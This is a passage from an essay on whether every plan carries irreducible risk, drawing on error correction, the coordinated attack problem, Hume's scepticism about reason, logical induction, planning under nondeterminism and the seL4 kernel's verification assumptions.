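If five independent readings are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and each additional pair of readings divides that error rate by about six. The rate never reaches zero, because all *n* readings can be wrong together with probability 0.05^*n*. Independent noise thus supports the claim that every plan is risky if "risky" means having a non-zero chance of failure, but it doesn't set a minimum risk above zero.

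Now suppose the sign itself is wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because two patients swapped rooms. This is a common-cause error, which affects all the robot's checks at once. When the sign is wrong, reading it more accurately makes the robot more likely to go to the wrong room.

| Readings | Error if the sign is always right | Error if the sign is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.9% |
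| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% |

A robot that overlooks the common cause will also become far too confident. Suppose it starts with equal credence in the two rooms, and every reading says "left". If it treats the sign as infallible, each reading multiplies the odds by 19, and after three readings they are 6,859 to 1. If it allows for a wrong sign, the odds after *n* such readings are

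(0.99 × 0.95^*n* + 0.01 × 0.05^*n*) to (0.01 × 0.95^*n* + 0.99 × 0.05^*n*).

This gives odds of about 16 to 1 after one reading, 78 to 1 after two and 98 to 1 after three, and they never pass 99 to 1. Most of the agreement between the readings is evidence about what the sign says rather than about the patient.

Rereading the sign can't reduce the error rate below 1%, but the robot may have other options. If it can also scan the patient's wristband, and the wristband is wrong 1% of the time independently of the sign, both will be wrong in only 1 in 10,000 deliveries. But if the hospital printed both from the same admissions record, an error in the record will affect both, and comparing them won't reveal it.

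Acting can reduce the precision gained from repeated measurement. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot tries to move 0.7 metres but moves 0.8. They model a noisy move as a set of exact moves, one for each distance the robot might cover, and the robot controls only the distance it commands. To track its position, it has to spread its credence over the possible distances and then narrow it again with its sensor. If each position reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the average of sixteen independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.05. After a move whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation for the new position is √(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.11. This single move more than doubles the robot's uncertainty, so it will have to measure its position again.

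### Very small error and zero error

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity, and that for any transmission rate below it there are codes that make the probability of error as small as one likes. A channel that flips each binary digit 5% of the time has a capacity of about 0.71 bits per digit. Repeating each digit more times makes errors rarer, but conveys less information per digit sent. Shannon showed that the sender can instead keep a steady rate of, say, 0.7 bits per digit and make errors rarer by encoding longer blocks of digits together.

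In 1956 Shannon asked how much information a channel can carry with no possibility of error, which he called its zero-error capacity. For a channel that randomly flips digits, this capacity is zero, because noise can turn any string of digits into any other of the same length, and the receiver can never rule out any of the possible messages. Together with Shannon's earlier result, this makes precise the reading on which "risky" means having a non-zero chance of failure.

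Some noisy channels do allow communication without error. Suppose a panel can light up in five colours, numbered 1 to 5 and arranged in a ring, and a viewer sometimes mistakes a colour for the next one in the ring but never for any other. If the sender uses only colours 1 and 3, the viewer sees 1 or 2 when 1 is sent and 3 or 4 when 3 is sent, so she always knows which was sent. Two signals in a row can then carry four messages. Shannon found that the pairs (1,1), (2,3), (3,5), (4,2) and (5,4) can carry five messages without error, and in 1979 László Lovász proved that no error-free code for this channel achieves a higher rate.

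The premise that perception is noisy therefore does not by itself show that a message might be misread. The noise must also be able to make different messages look the same. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the panel may be faulty, and that "never" is an assumption about it, but this reply relies on the premise that background knowledge may be false.

### The coordinated attack problem

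Communication raises a further difficulty when two agents must act together. Halpern and Moses (1990) illustrate this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* with a story the computer scientist Jim Gray told in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

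Generals A and B will attack only together, and any message between them may be lost. A sends word to attack at dawn but doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough. With no messages, B hasn't heard of the attack. Now suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the receiver must attack even if the message never arrives. Then *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

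Two generals whose messages may be lost can be guaranteed to attack together only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking. Two people have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough. The generals can be certain that neither attacks alone only if neither attacks at all, which rules out a victory.

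The proof assumes that at any moment all later messages may fail, and that a general who hears nothing must consider it possible that none of his own messages arrived. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) observes that textbooks rarely discuss how drastic these conditions are, although how messages can get lost is an important part of the problem. If both generals know that the enemy can capture at most two messengers, for example, A can send three, and both can rely on the message arriving. They also don't need a messenger if they agreed, before they parted, to attack at dawn.

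If the generals don't require a guarantee, they can make the risk of failure very small. Suppose each messenger has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A sends three and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. The plan fails only if all three get lost, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. With ten messengers, the probability is one in ten billion. Sending more messengers can make the risk as small as the generals like, though never zero. As with the door sign, this works only if the failures are independent. If there is a 0.5% chance that the enemy holds the only road all night and stops every messenger, the risk stays above 0.5% however many A sends.

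The generals also have to finish before dawn, which limits how many rounds of messages they can exchange. In *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, Patt-Shamir (2026) reports a formula for two parties who can each send a message in every round but don't learn whether it arrived. The parties may start with different preferences, but if they start with the same one, they must follow it. If a message arrives with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the lowest achievable probability of disagreement after *r* rounds is min(*q*, *p*² + *q*²)^*r*. When 10% of messages fail, this is 0.1^*r*, or 0.1% after three rounds, so B's replies cannot improve on A's three messengers. When more than half of all messages fail, the parties do better if, in each round, each adopts the other's preference when it hears it and otherwise keeps its own.

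An enemy who chooses which messages to intercept is much harder to deal with than random loss. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that the generals can still limit the danger with random choices that the enemy cannot see. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse such a method for *R* rounds of messages. One general secretly rolls an *R*-sided die and includes the result in his messages. Each general counts the levels of knowledge he has reached, and attacks only if he knows the die result and his count is at least that high. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the counts differ and the die result equals the higher one. The enemy has to choose which messages to intercept without seeing the die, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1/*R*.

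Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk whatever the enemy chooses. A general must attack with probability 0 if no messages arrive and with probability 1 if all arrive. The proof connects these two cases through *R* steps, and at each step a general's probability of attacking can rise by at most the permitted risk of disagreement, so that risk must be at least 1/*R*. The generals therefore need 1,000 rounds to reduce it to 0.1%, instead of the three that were enough against random loss. If each round takes two hours, that is 83 days, so the resource reading applies to generals who must attack at dawn, even though more rounds would always reduce the risk.

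## Mistakes in reasoning and doubts about one's own reliability

An agent can observe everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The hospital robot may read a patient's weight without error, apply a valid formula, and get the wrong dose because a digit changes in its memory during the multiplication. Unlike a robot that has misread a sign, it has all the information it needs to correct the mistake by redoing the calculation.

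### Hume on calculation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739) that even mathematical knowledge is only probable for the people who have it. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people often make mistakes when they apply them. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", and that how sure people should be depends on how often such reasoning has been right or wrong in the past and on how complicated the question is.

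Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, describes someone who has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if her answer is wrong. If she has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, she should be willing to pay $50 to insure against a mistake, even though the equation has a definite solution and the method for finding it is infallible.

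Hume gives the example of a mathematician who does not fully trust a proof he has just found. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows more when his friends approve it, and is greatest when the learned world accepts it. Hume takes this gradual growth as a sign that the confidence was always a matter of probability. Agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose two people solve the equation independently, each with a 95% chance of being right, and when both are wrong they get the same wrong answer one time in ten. If their answers agree, the odds that they are right are 0.9025 to 0.00025, or about 3,600 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for one person alone.

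His other example is merchants with long accounts, who do not rely only on the bookkeeper's skill but also arrange the accounts so that mistakes show up. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk records every transaction twice, and the two sets of entries must have the same total. This catches many recording mistakes, but if the clerk copies a wrong invoice into both sets, the totals still match.

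Hume extends his conclusion to the simplest sums. Nobody thinks that a very long addition gives more than probability. One can shorten it one number at a time until only two are left, and nobody can say at what length probability turns into certainty. He adds that if every single addition were certain, the total would be too. This last step is weak, because a clerk adding a long column can get every single addition right and still get the total wrong by forgetting to carry a digit, misremembering a running total or losing her place. Hume's argument succeeds for the robot's dose and for any calculation that takes several steps, but it gives little reason to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2.

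### Uncertainty about logic

Standard probability theory does not allow for doubts about calculation. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, because the agent has to recognize every logical consequence of what it believes.

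The betting arguments for the rules of probability also require logical omniscience. Suppose the correct dose is 510 mg, and the robot has a credence of 0.999 that it is. The robot will then sell for 99.9p a bet that pays £1 if the dose is 510 mg. Anyone who has done the multiplication can buy the bet and make a certain profit of 0.1p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. It seems reasonable for the robot to have a small doubt about its arithmetic, so these arguments require too much.

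In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, under which an agent has to respect an implication only after recognising it. *B* can therefore be less probable than *A* until the agent learns that *B* follows from *A*. The robot may then be 99.9% sure of its dose, but must revise that credence if it finds a proof or a mistake. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, however, the relaxed rule does not specify what credence the agent should have before it finds a proof. A robot that was 1% sure of the correct dose would also satisfy the rule.

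Another idea is to start with reasonable credences about mathematics and update them by Bayes' theorem after each proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why this fails in general. Because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computer program can assign probabilities that are consistent with everything a rich enough mathematical theory implies. An agent that computes its credences therefore starts with no fully correct hypothesis, and its credences may swing back and forth forever as it proves more theorems.

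Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, a method that treats credences as prices in an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds each sentence it proves to a list.

The traders in this market are programs that use each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell. Each trader's running time on day *n* must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

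For example, about one in ten of the known digits of π is a 7, and there seems to be no quick way to guess digits far along the sequence. If the market kept charging 20 cents for shares in claims that some distant digit is a 7, a trader could sell a thousand shares for $200 and pay out only about $100. The trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to learn to charge about 10 cents, long before the theorem-prover reaches those digits. Traders also prevent prices from swinging forever, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

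Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes suitable prices, and prove that they obey the rules of probability in the limit. They also prove that a sentence's price approaches $1 only if the theorem-prover will eventually prove that sentence. This condition is stricter than Cromwell's rule, which allows full credence in any logical truth, whether or not anyone has a proof.

However, logical induction guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day, and the robot needs its dose this morning. A trader exploits the market only if its gains are unlimited, so the market can lose a million dollars to a trader without being exploited. Even if the first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on the speed of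 convergence, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that an agent can have sensible credences about logic without being omniscient, but an agent with a deadline still has to judge its own reliability from its past record.

### Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits what an agent could achieve by trying to prove that it reasons correctly instead of relying on its record. The theorem applies to formal systems whose axioms a computer can list and which can express enough arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency.

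In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result. Suppose the system can prove that if a sentence *P* has a proof in the system, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *P*. If the system could prove its own soundness, and so prove this implication for every sentence, it could prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem follows by taking *P* to be 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, proving that 0 = 1 is true if it has a proof amounts to proving that it has no proof, which means that the system is consistent.

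*Embedded Agency* shows how Löb's theorem can mislead an agent that plans by looking for proofs. The agent can take either $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program. It searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and if it finds no proof, it takes the $10. Löb's theorem can lead it to prove the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

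If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5, and the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, but the agent goes wrong because it compares its options using "if" statements of this kind.

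Neither theorem implies that an agent's reasoning is unreliable. A system that cannot prove its own consistency may still be consistent, and everything it proves may be true. A stronger system can often prove the weaker one consistent, although this will not reassure someone who doubts the stronger system even more. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

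Gödel's and Löb's theorems also give no error rate. They apply to systems that follow their rules perfectly, whereas the robot gets one dose in a thousand wrong because it sometimes fails to follow its rules. The theorems don't prevent engineers from testing the robot on a hundred thousand doses and counting the mistakes. The resulting estimate wouldn't guarantee that the robot's next dose is right, but it would be evidence of how likely that dose is to be wrong.

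### Building reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann examined how reliable a machine can be if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that check the others. His basic method was to run several copies of a calculation and take a majority vote at each stage, so that errors do not build up.

Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, a processor gets each step wrong with probability 0.001, and any wrong step spoils the result. A single processor will then fail with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Now suppose three processors carry out each step, and each starts from the majority of the three previous results. If the processors fail independently, the risk of a wrong majority, calculated as for three readings of the door sign, is about 0.000003 at each step and 0.03% over 100 steps. But one part has to take the last vote and report the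 answer. If this part also fails with probability 0.001, the total risk is about 0.13%, mostly from that part.

Longer calculations need more copies. With a million steps, three processors would almost certainly fail at some point. If voting among more results is no less reliable, five would reduce the risk of failure before the last vote to about 1%, and seven to about 0.0035%. Adding copies can make that risk as small as one likes, but the last vote will still fail one time in a thousand.

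The method also requires fairly good parts to begin with. Suppose three copies of a yes-or-no result are each wrong with probability *x*, and the part that takes the vote fails with probability *e*. The result of the vote is then wrong with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

Von Neumann found that repeated votes of this kind can keep the error rate below one half only if *e* is less than 1/6. If *e* is 0.001, the error rate settles just above 0.001.

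An engineer who can afford a better part for the last vote can lower this minimum, so it supports only the resource reading of the claim that risk is irreducible. Redundancy is pointless if the dose takes only one step to calculate, because three processors and a voting part with the same error rate will be wrong slightly more often than one processor alone. Voting also doesn't catch a common-cause error, such as the same wrong formula in every processor.

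### Doubts about doubts

Hume's second argument goes much further than his first. Suppose someone judges that she is 95% reliable at solving equations. That judgement may also be mistaken, so Hume thinks she has to judge how reliable she is at assessing her own reliability. This new judgement is itself only probable, so it needs assessing too, and so on without end. Hume claims that each new doubt must reduce her confidence in her solutions, even if she decides that her earlier judgement was good. He concludes that after endless doubts she would have no confidence left.

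If Hume is right, fallibilism leads to scepticism, but he does not think anyone can live as a sceptic. He says that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after one or two rounds of doubt the mind becomes strained and further doubts lose their influence. He concludes that belief has more to do with feeling than with thinking.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that checking a judgement and finding it reliable should increase one's confidence, not reduce it. Millican thinks this shows Hume's argument is incomplete, because Hume never explains why a favourable check must count against the original judgement. But Hume could reply that a person who had taken her reliability for granted should become less confident when she realises it is limited.

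Several philosophers have tried to express the argument in terms of probability. On their reading, the credence in the solution is the probability that it is right if the check on it is sound, multiplied by the probability that the check is sound. That second probability depends in the same way on a further check. If every probability is 0.9, the credence after *n* checks is 0.9^*n*, which shrinks towards 0. Willard Van Orman Quine replied that the product need not shrink to 0 if the probabilities approach 1 quickly enough. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on comes to about 0.89, though Hume was not thinking of doubts that fade so quickly.

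Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, find a more basic mistake in the multiplication. It leaves out the possibility that the solution is right although the check is unsound. A robot whose self-test is broken may still calculate the correct dose. The correct formula adds the two cases:

P(right) = P(right given sound check) × P(sound check) + P(right given unsound check) × P(unsound check).

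Suppose the robot's belief about the dose is right with probability 0.9 if the check on it is sound and 0.3 if it is not, and that the same figures apply to each check and the check above it. If the robot is certain that its first check is sound, its credence in the dose is 0.9. If it doubts the first check but is certain of the one above, its credence is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84.

The table shows what happens as the chain of checks gets longer. The last column is for a robot whose credence in the final check is only 0.5.

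| Number of checks | Multiplication only | Both cases, certain of final check | Both cases, unsure of final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| No end | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The limit is the credence *x* that another check would leave unchanged, so *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.75. The first additional doubt lowers the credence by 0.06, the next by 0.036 and the next by about 0.022. As Peijnenburg and Atkinson explain, the influence of each further doubt shrinks to nothing, but the credence does not. Doubts can even raise a credence, as in the last column.

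The credence of 0.75 is still well below 0.9, so an agent that doubts its own checks may have to accept more risk than it first thought. The limit also depends on how likely the belief is to be right when a check is unsound. If that probability is 0, the formula reduces to multiplication, and Hume's argument succeeds. Multiplication is right for a bet that pays only if every horse in a list wins its race, but a dose usually has some chance of being right even when a check on it is unsound.

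Another objection to the multiplication is that if the credence in a claim falls to 0, the credence in its opposite rises to 1, a conclusion Hume would not have wanted. David Owen (2015), in *Scepticism with regard to reason*, rejects this reading because Hume was arguing for the loss of all belief, not for certainty that the claim is false. Millican suggests that Hume measured probability on a different scale, as the number of favourable cases minus the number of unfavourable ones, divided by the total. On this scale, 0 means indifference, which corresponds to a credence of 0.5.

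The correct formula can also produce indifference. Millican compares Hume's regress to a report that passes along a line of witnesses. If the report is "yes" or "no" and each witness reverses it 10% of the time, it is right with probability 0.9 after one witness, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and the probability approaches 0.5 as the line grows. This is the case in which a belief is right with probability 0.9 if the check is sound and 0.1 if it is not. Hume's conclusion is therefore consistent with the laws of probability, but they do not support his claim that it always follows. The last witness knows only what the previous one told her, whereas the robot still has the weight, the formula and its working when it begins to doubt its self-test.

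### Whether reason requires endless doubt

Scholars disagree about what Hume meant the argument to show. William Morris and Annette Baier think he was attacking a narrow, overly intellectual picture of reason by showing that people who fitted it would believe nothing. Owen thinks Hume's target was reason in general, partly because Hume says we can find no error in the argument, which would be odd if he were exposing a false theory. Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, replies that Hume meant there is no error if one assumes that belief is simply an act of thought, an assumption Hume rejects.

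Millican thinks Hume did accept the argument when he wrote it, and that it fails on any of these readings because reason does not require anyone to keep doubting. He returns to the person with the quadratic equation, who has a good reason to ask how reliable she is because the answer determines how much she should pay for insurance. If she then doubts the 95% figure, it makes sense to go back to her records and count again. She does not need to estimate how good she is at estimating her own reliability.

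Such an estimate would help only if she had evidence for it. For example, if she discovered that her past estimates of her reliability were always three percentage points too high, she should lower her estimate from 95% to 92% and be willing to pay $80 for insurance instead of $50. But she would have no reason to change her solution to the equation, which would still be far more likely to be right than any other. If she went up another level, she would probably have no records, and her doubts would be speculation.

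Morris argues that stopping at any level of assessment is arbitrary. If a person should assess her first judgement because it might be wrong, she should assess that assessment for the same reason. Millican answers that Hume himself judges a method by its past success. By that standard, endless doubt is terrible, because it would make people abandon ways of reasoning that have worked more than 90% of the time.

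Millican's answer seems right. Someone can stop at the second level without thinking her estimate is infallible. She may have no evidence about whether to raise or lower it, and further checking takes time. Peijnenburg and Atkinson's calculation also makes the charge of arbitrariness less worrying, since with figures like those in the table, it makes little difference whether she stops after five checks or ten.

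### Evidence about one's own reliability

Philosophers now discuss Hume's first argument under the name of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has handled her other evidence. In a 2010 paper, the American philosopher David Christensen describes a hospital doctor who has diagnosed a patient and prescribed a drug. A nurse then reminds the doctor that she has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor learns nothing new about the patient's illness, and the symptoms may fully support her diagnosis, but Christensen argues that she should be less confident in it until she rechecks it.

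On Christensen's account, a tired doctor has to set aside her original reasoning when she decides how far to trust it. Otherwise she could argue that the symptoms clearly point to the illness she diagnosed, so her diagnosis is correct and her tiredness did no harm. A badly impaired doctor could make the same argument with equal confidence. Christensen admits that a doctor who sets aside perfect reasoning will believe her diagnosis less firmly than the symptoms justify. This drawback is clearest in mathematics, where a person may have a flawless proof and still have good reason not to be sure of its conclusion.

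Christensen also discusses two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Suppose each is right 95% of the time, and they get the same wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong. The probability that the first friend is right, given that they disagree, is

0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.00225) ≈ 0.49.

She should therefore go from being nearly sure of $43 to thinking it about as likely as not, and add up the bill again. Thomas Kelly objects that her confidence should still depend partly on what the numbers on the bill actually add up to. If she added them correctly and her friend made a mistake, he thinks she has better reason for her answer than her friend has for his.

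Kelly is right that one of them reasoned better, but this is little help to someone who has to act before finding out which. If doctors who have been awake for 36 hours are wrong in 20% of their diagnoses, a hospital that lets them prescribe without a recheck will give the wrong treatment to one in five of their patients. Some of those doctors will have reasoned perfectly, but any doctor who can't tell whether they are one of them should plan for a 20% chance of being wrong.

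## Proofs that a plan will work, and the chance that their assumptions are false

Some plans come with a proof that they will work, and this is the strongest objection to the argument that every plan is risky. Computer scientists can prove that a robot will reach its goal even if it doesn't know where it is, what its next action will do or how far off its sensors are. Such a proof seems to let the robot rule out failure, so statement (5) of the argument looks false. But the proof covers only the cases that its assumptions allow, and those assumptions may be false.

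### Plans that succeed in every case

A conformant plan works from every possible starting state without any sensing. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) describes a way to search for such plans. Suppose a power cut has left the hospital robot without a camera, somewhere in a corridor with five positions, and its charger is at the left end. Each move left takes the robot one position, or leaves it in place if it is already at the end wall, so four moves left bring it to the charger from anywhere. The robot could start in any of the five positions, and each move removes one possibility, so its final position is certain even though it has observed nothing.

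The proof assumes that the corridor has only five positions, that the wall stops the robot, and that every move works. If a wheel might slip on any move, no conformant plan exists, because it might slip on every move, however long the plan is.

A strong plan also succeeds in every case, but it may use observations. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003) contrasts strong plans with weak ones, which have only a chance of success. If a door is either locked or unlocked and the key always works, "Try the door, and if it is locked, use the key" is a strong plan for entering the room. It fails if somebody has wedged a chair against the door, a possibility the model leaves out.

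*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) explains how a planner can find strong plans by working backwards from the goal. The planner builds up a set of states from which success is certain. It first finds every state in which some action leads to the goal whatever its outcome, then keeps adding states in which some action is sure to lead into the set. If the set comes to include every possible starting state, there is a strong plan. If it stops growing before then, there is none, so the same search can prove that a guarantee is impossible.

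*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) points out that no strong plan exists for picking up objects that may keep slipping from a robot's hand. The robot can still use a strong cyclic plan, such as trying again until it succeeds. Success always remains possible under such a plan, and if the plan ends, it ends at the goal. If each attempt works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then endless failure, like an endless run of heads, is possible but has probability 0.

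The computer scientist Vaishak Belle, in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* (2022), explains that strong cyclic planning relies on an assumption called fairness. If the robot repeats an action forever, each possible outcome must happen infinitely often. A jammed gripper violates this assumption. A gripper that wears out can also defeat the plan. If its first attempt works with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, the third with probability 1/16 and so on, then each attempt has some chance of success, but the probability that they all fail is about 0.58.

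Belle states that when outcomes are discrete, a plan will finish with probability 1 if finishing always remains possible. The worn gripper is a counterexample, since it passes through infinitely many states of wear. The result needs a further condition, such as a world with finitely many states and a plan with finite memory.

Robust control, a branch of engineering, gives guarantees that hold for errors of any size up to a known limit. Suppose the robot drives down the middle of a corridor with 10 cm to spare on each side. Every second it measures its distance from the centre line and steers back by that amount. The measurement is wrong by at most 1 cm, and bumps in the floor push the robot at most 3 cm before the next correction. These two limits are enough to prove, without using probabilities, that the robot will never be more than 4 cm off the line after its first correction.

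The limits may be wrong. If the bumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, about one in 370 will be larger than 3 cm. A bump of 3.5 cm breaks the assumption but does no harm, because the robot has room to spare. If a passing trolley pushes the robot 20 cm, both the assumption and the plan fail.

As with the five-colour panel, noisy perception does not by itself make the plan risky, because the robot stays clear of the walls even if every measurement is wrong. The remaining doubt is about a few specific assumptions, which engineers can test.

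### Goals that no plan can guarantee

Belle also proves that some goals have no guaranteed plan. He asks separately whether a plan is sure to stop and whether it is sure to have reached its goal when it stops. The table gives five of his nine examples.

| Task | Does the plan stop? | Has it reached the goal if it stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Chop down a tree, checking after each chop | Always | Always |
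| Make one random move and end anywhere except the starting point | Always | With probability 1 |
| Make one random move and end beyond a certain line | Always | With probability below 1 |
| Flip a coin until it lands tails, then chop down a tree | With probability 1 | Always |
| The same, but a coin that lands heads once will land heads forever | With probability below 1 | Always |

In the second task, the length of the move can take any value in a continuous range. A move of exactly zero is possible but has probability 0, so the plan succeeds with probability 1 but not in every possible case. In the last task, the agent is stuck if the first flip lands heads. Belle compares this to a robot on Mars that falls into a ditch and can't get out. If every route to the goal passes a ditch that the robot can't be sure of avoiding, no plan can guarantee success.

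These results concern particular problems and don't show that every plan is risky. The first task in the table has a guaranteed plan. Belle also assumes sensing is exact, so the failures come from the effects of actions, which the argument's premises leave out.

### Plans that succeed often enough

An agent that can't guarantee a plan will work can look for one that is likely enough to work. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a planner called BURIDAN that stops when a plan's probability of success reaches a threshold set by the user.

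In their example, a robot has to pick up a block and needs a plan that works at least 90% of the time. Its gripper is wet with probability 0.3. It picks up the block with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet. BURIDAN first considers simply picking up the block, which works with probability

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

This is too low, so the planner looks for a way to make success more likely and adds a step that dries a wet gripper with probability 0.8. The gripper is then still wet with probability 0.06, and the plan works with probability

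0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923.

BURIDAN can stop here, although the gripper may be wet and the robot may miss. It can leave some of the plan's conditions uncertain, while a planner that demanded proof of success would have to guarantee them all. Further drying would bring the probability of success closer to 0.95 but never above it. If the robot also tried twice to pick up the block, the probability would rise to about 0.98.

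A threshold can also account for uncertainty about the state of the world. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) describes an agent facing a tree that is either wooden with thickness 1 (probability 0.4), wooden with thickness 2 (0.4), or metal (0.2). The plan is to keep chopping until the tree falls. It can succeed on either wooden tree but never on the metal one, so it meets a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.9.

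The calculated probability can be wrong if the figures used to calculate it are wrong. If the gripper is wet half the time instead of 30% of the time, BURIDAN's two-step plan works with probability 0.905, which still meets the threshold. If drying also works only half the time, the probability falls to about 0.84, which is too low. Like a proof that a plan always succeeds, a proof that it meets its threshold depends on its assumptions being true.

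### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists have argued about this limitation since the 1970s, mainly over proofs that programs are correct. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove that a program will work on a physical machine. One can prove things about an abstract machine because its rules hold by definition. A real computer is made of parts that may break or behave differently from their description, so claims about it need evidence from observation. Fetzer concluded that one can verify a physical system only by assuming that such claims are true.

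The article drew angry responses, including a joint letter from ten computer scientists. Critics said that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody in the field held, since people who verify programs know that their proofs concern models. The logician Jon Barwise compared program verification to the rest of applied mathematics. An engineer can learn about a bridge from a proof about a model of it if the model fits well enough, and engineers still use calculations even though the fit is imperfect.

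Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but proofs are still useful, as his critics argued. The operating-system kernel seL4 is a good test case for how much a proof leaves to be checked in other ways, because its developers have published a list of what their proofs assume.

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the code of one kernel, seL4, does what its specification says. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of code, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean roughly 9 to 26 bugs in code of that length. If its assumptions hold,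 the proof rules out every bug that would make the code depart from the specification.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, which include the following:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
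- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

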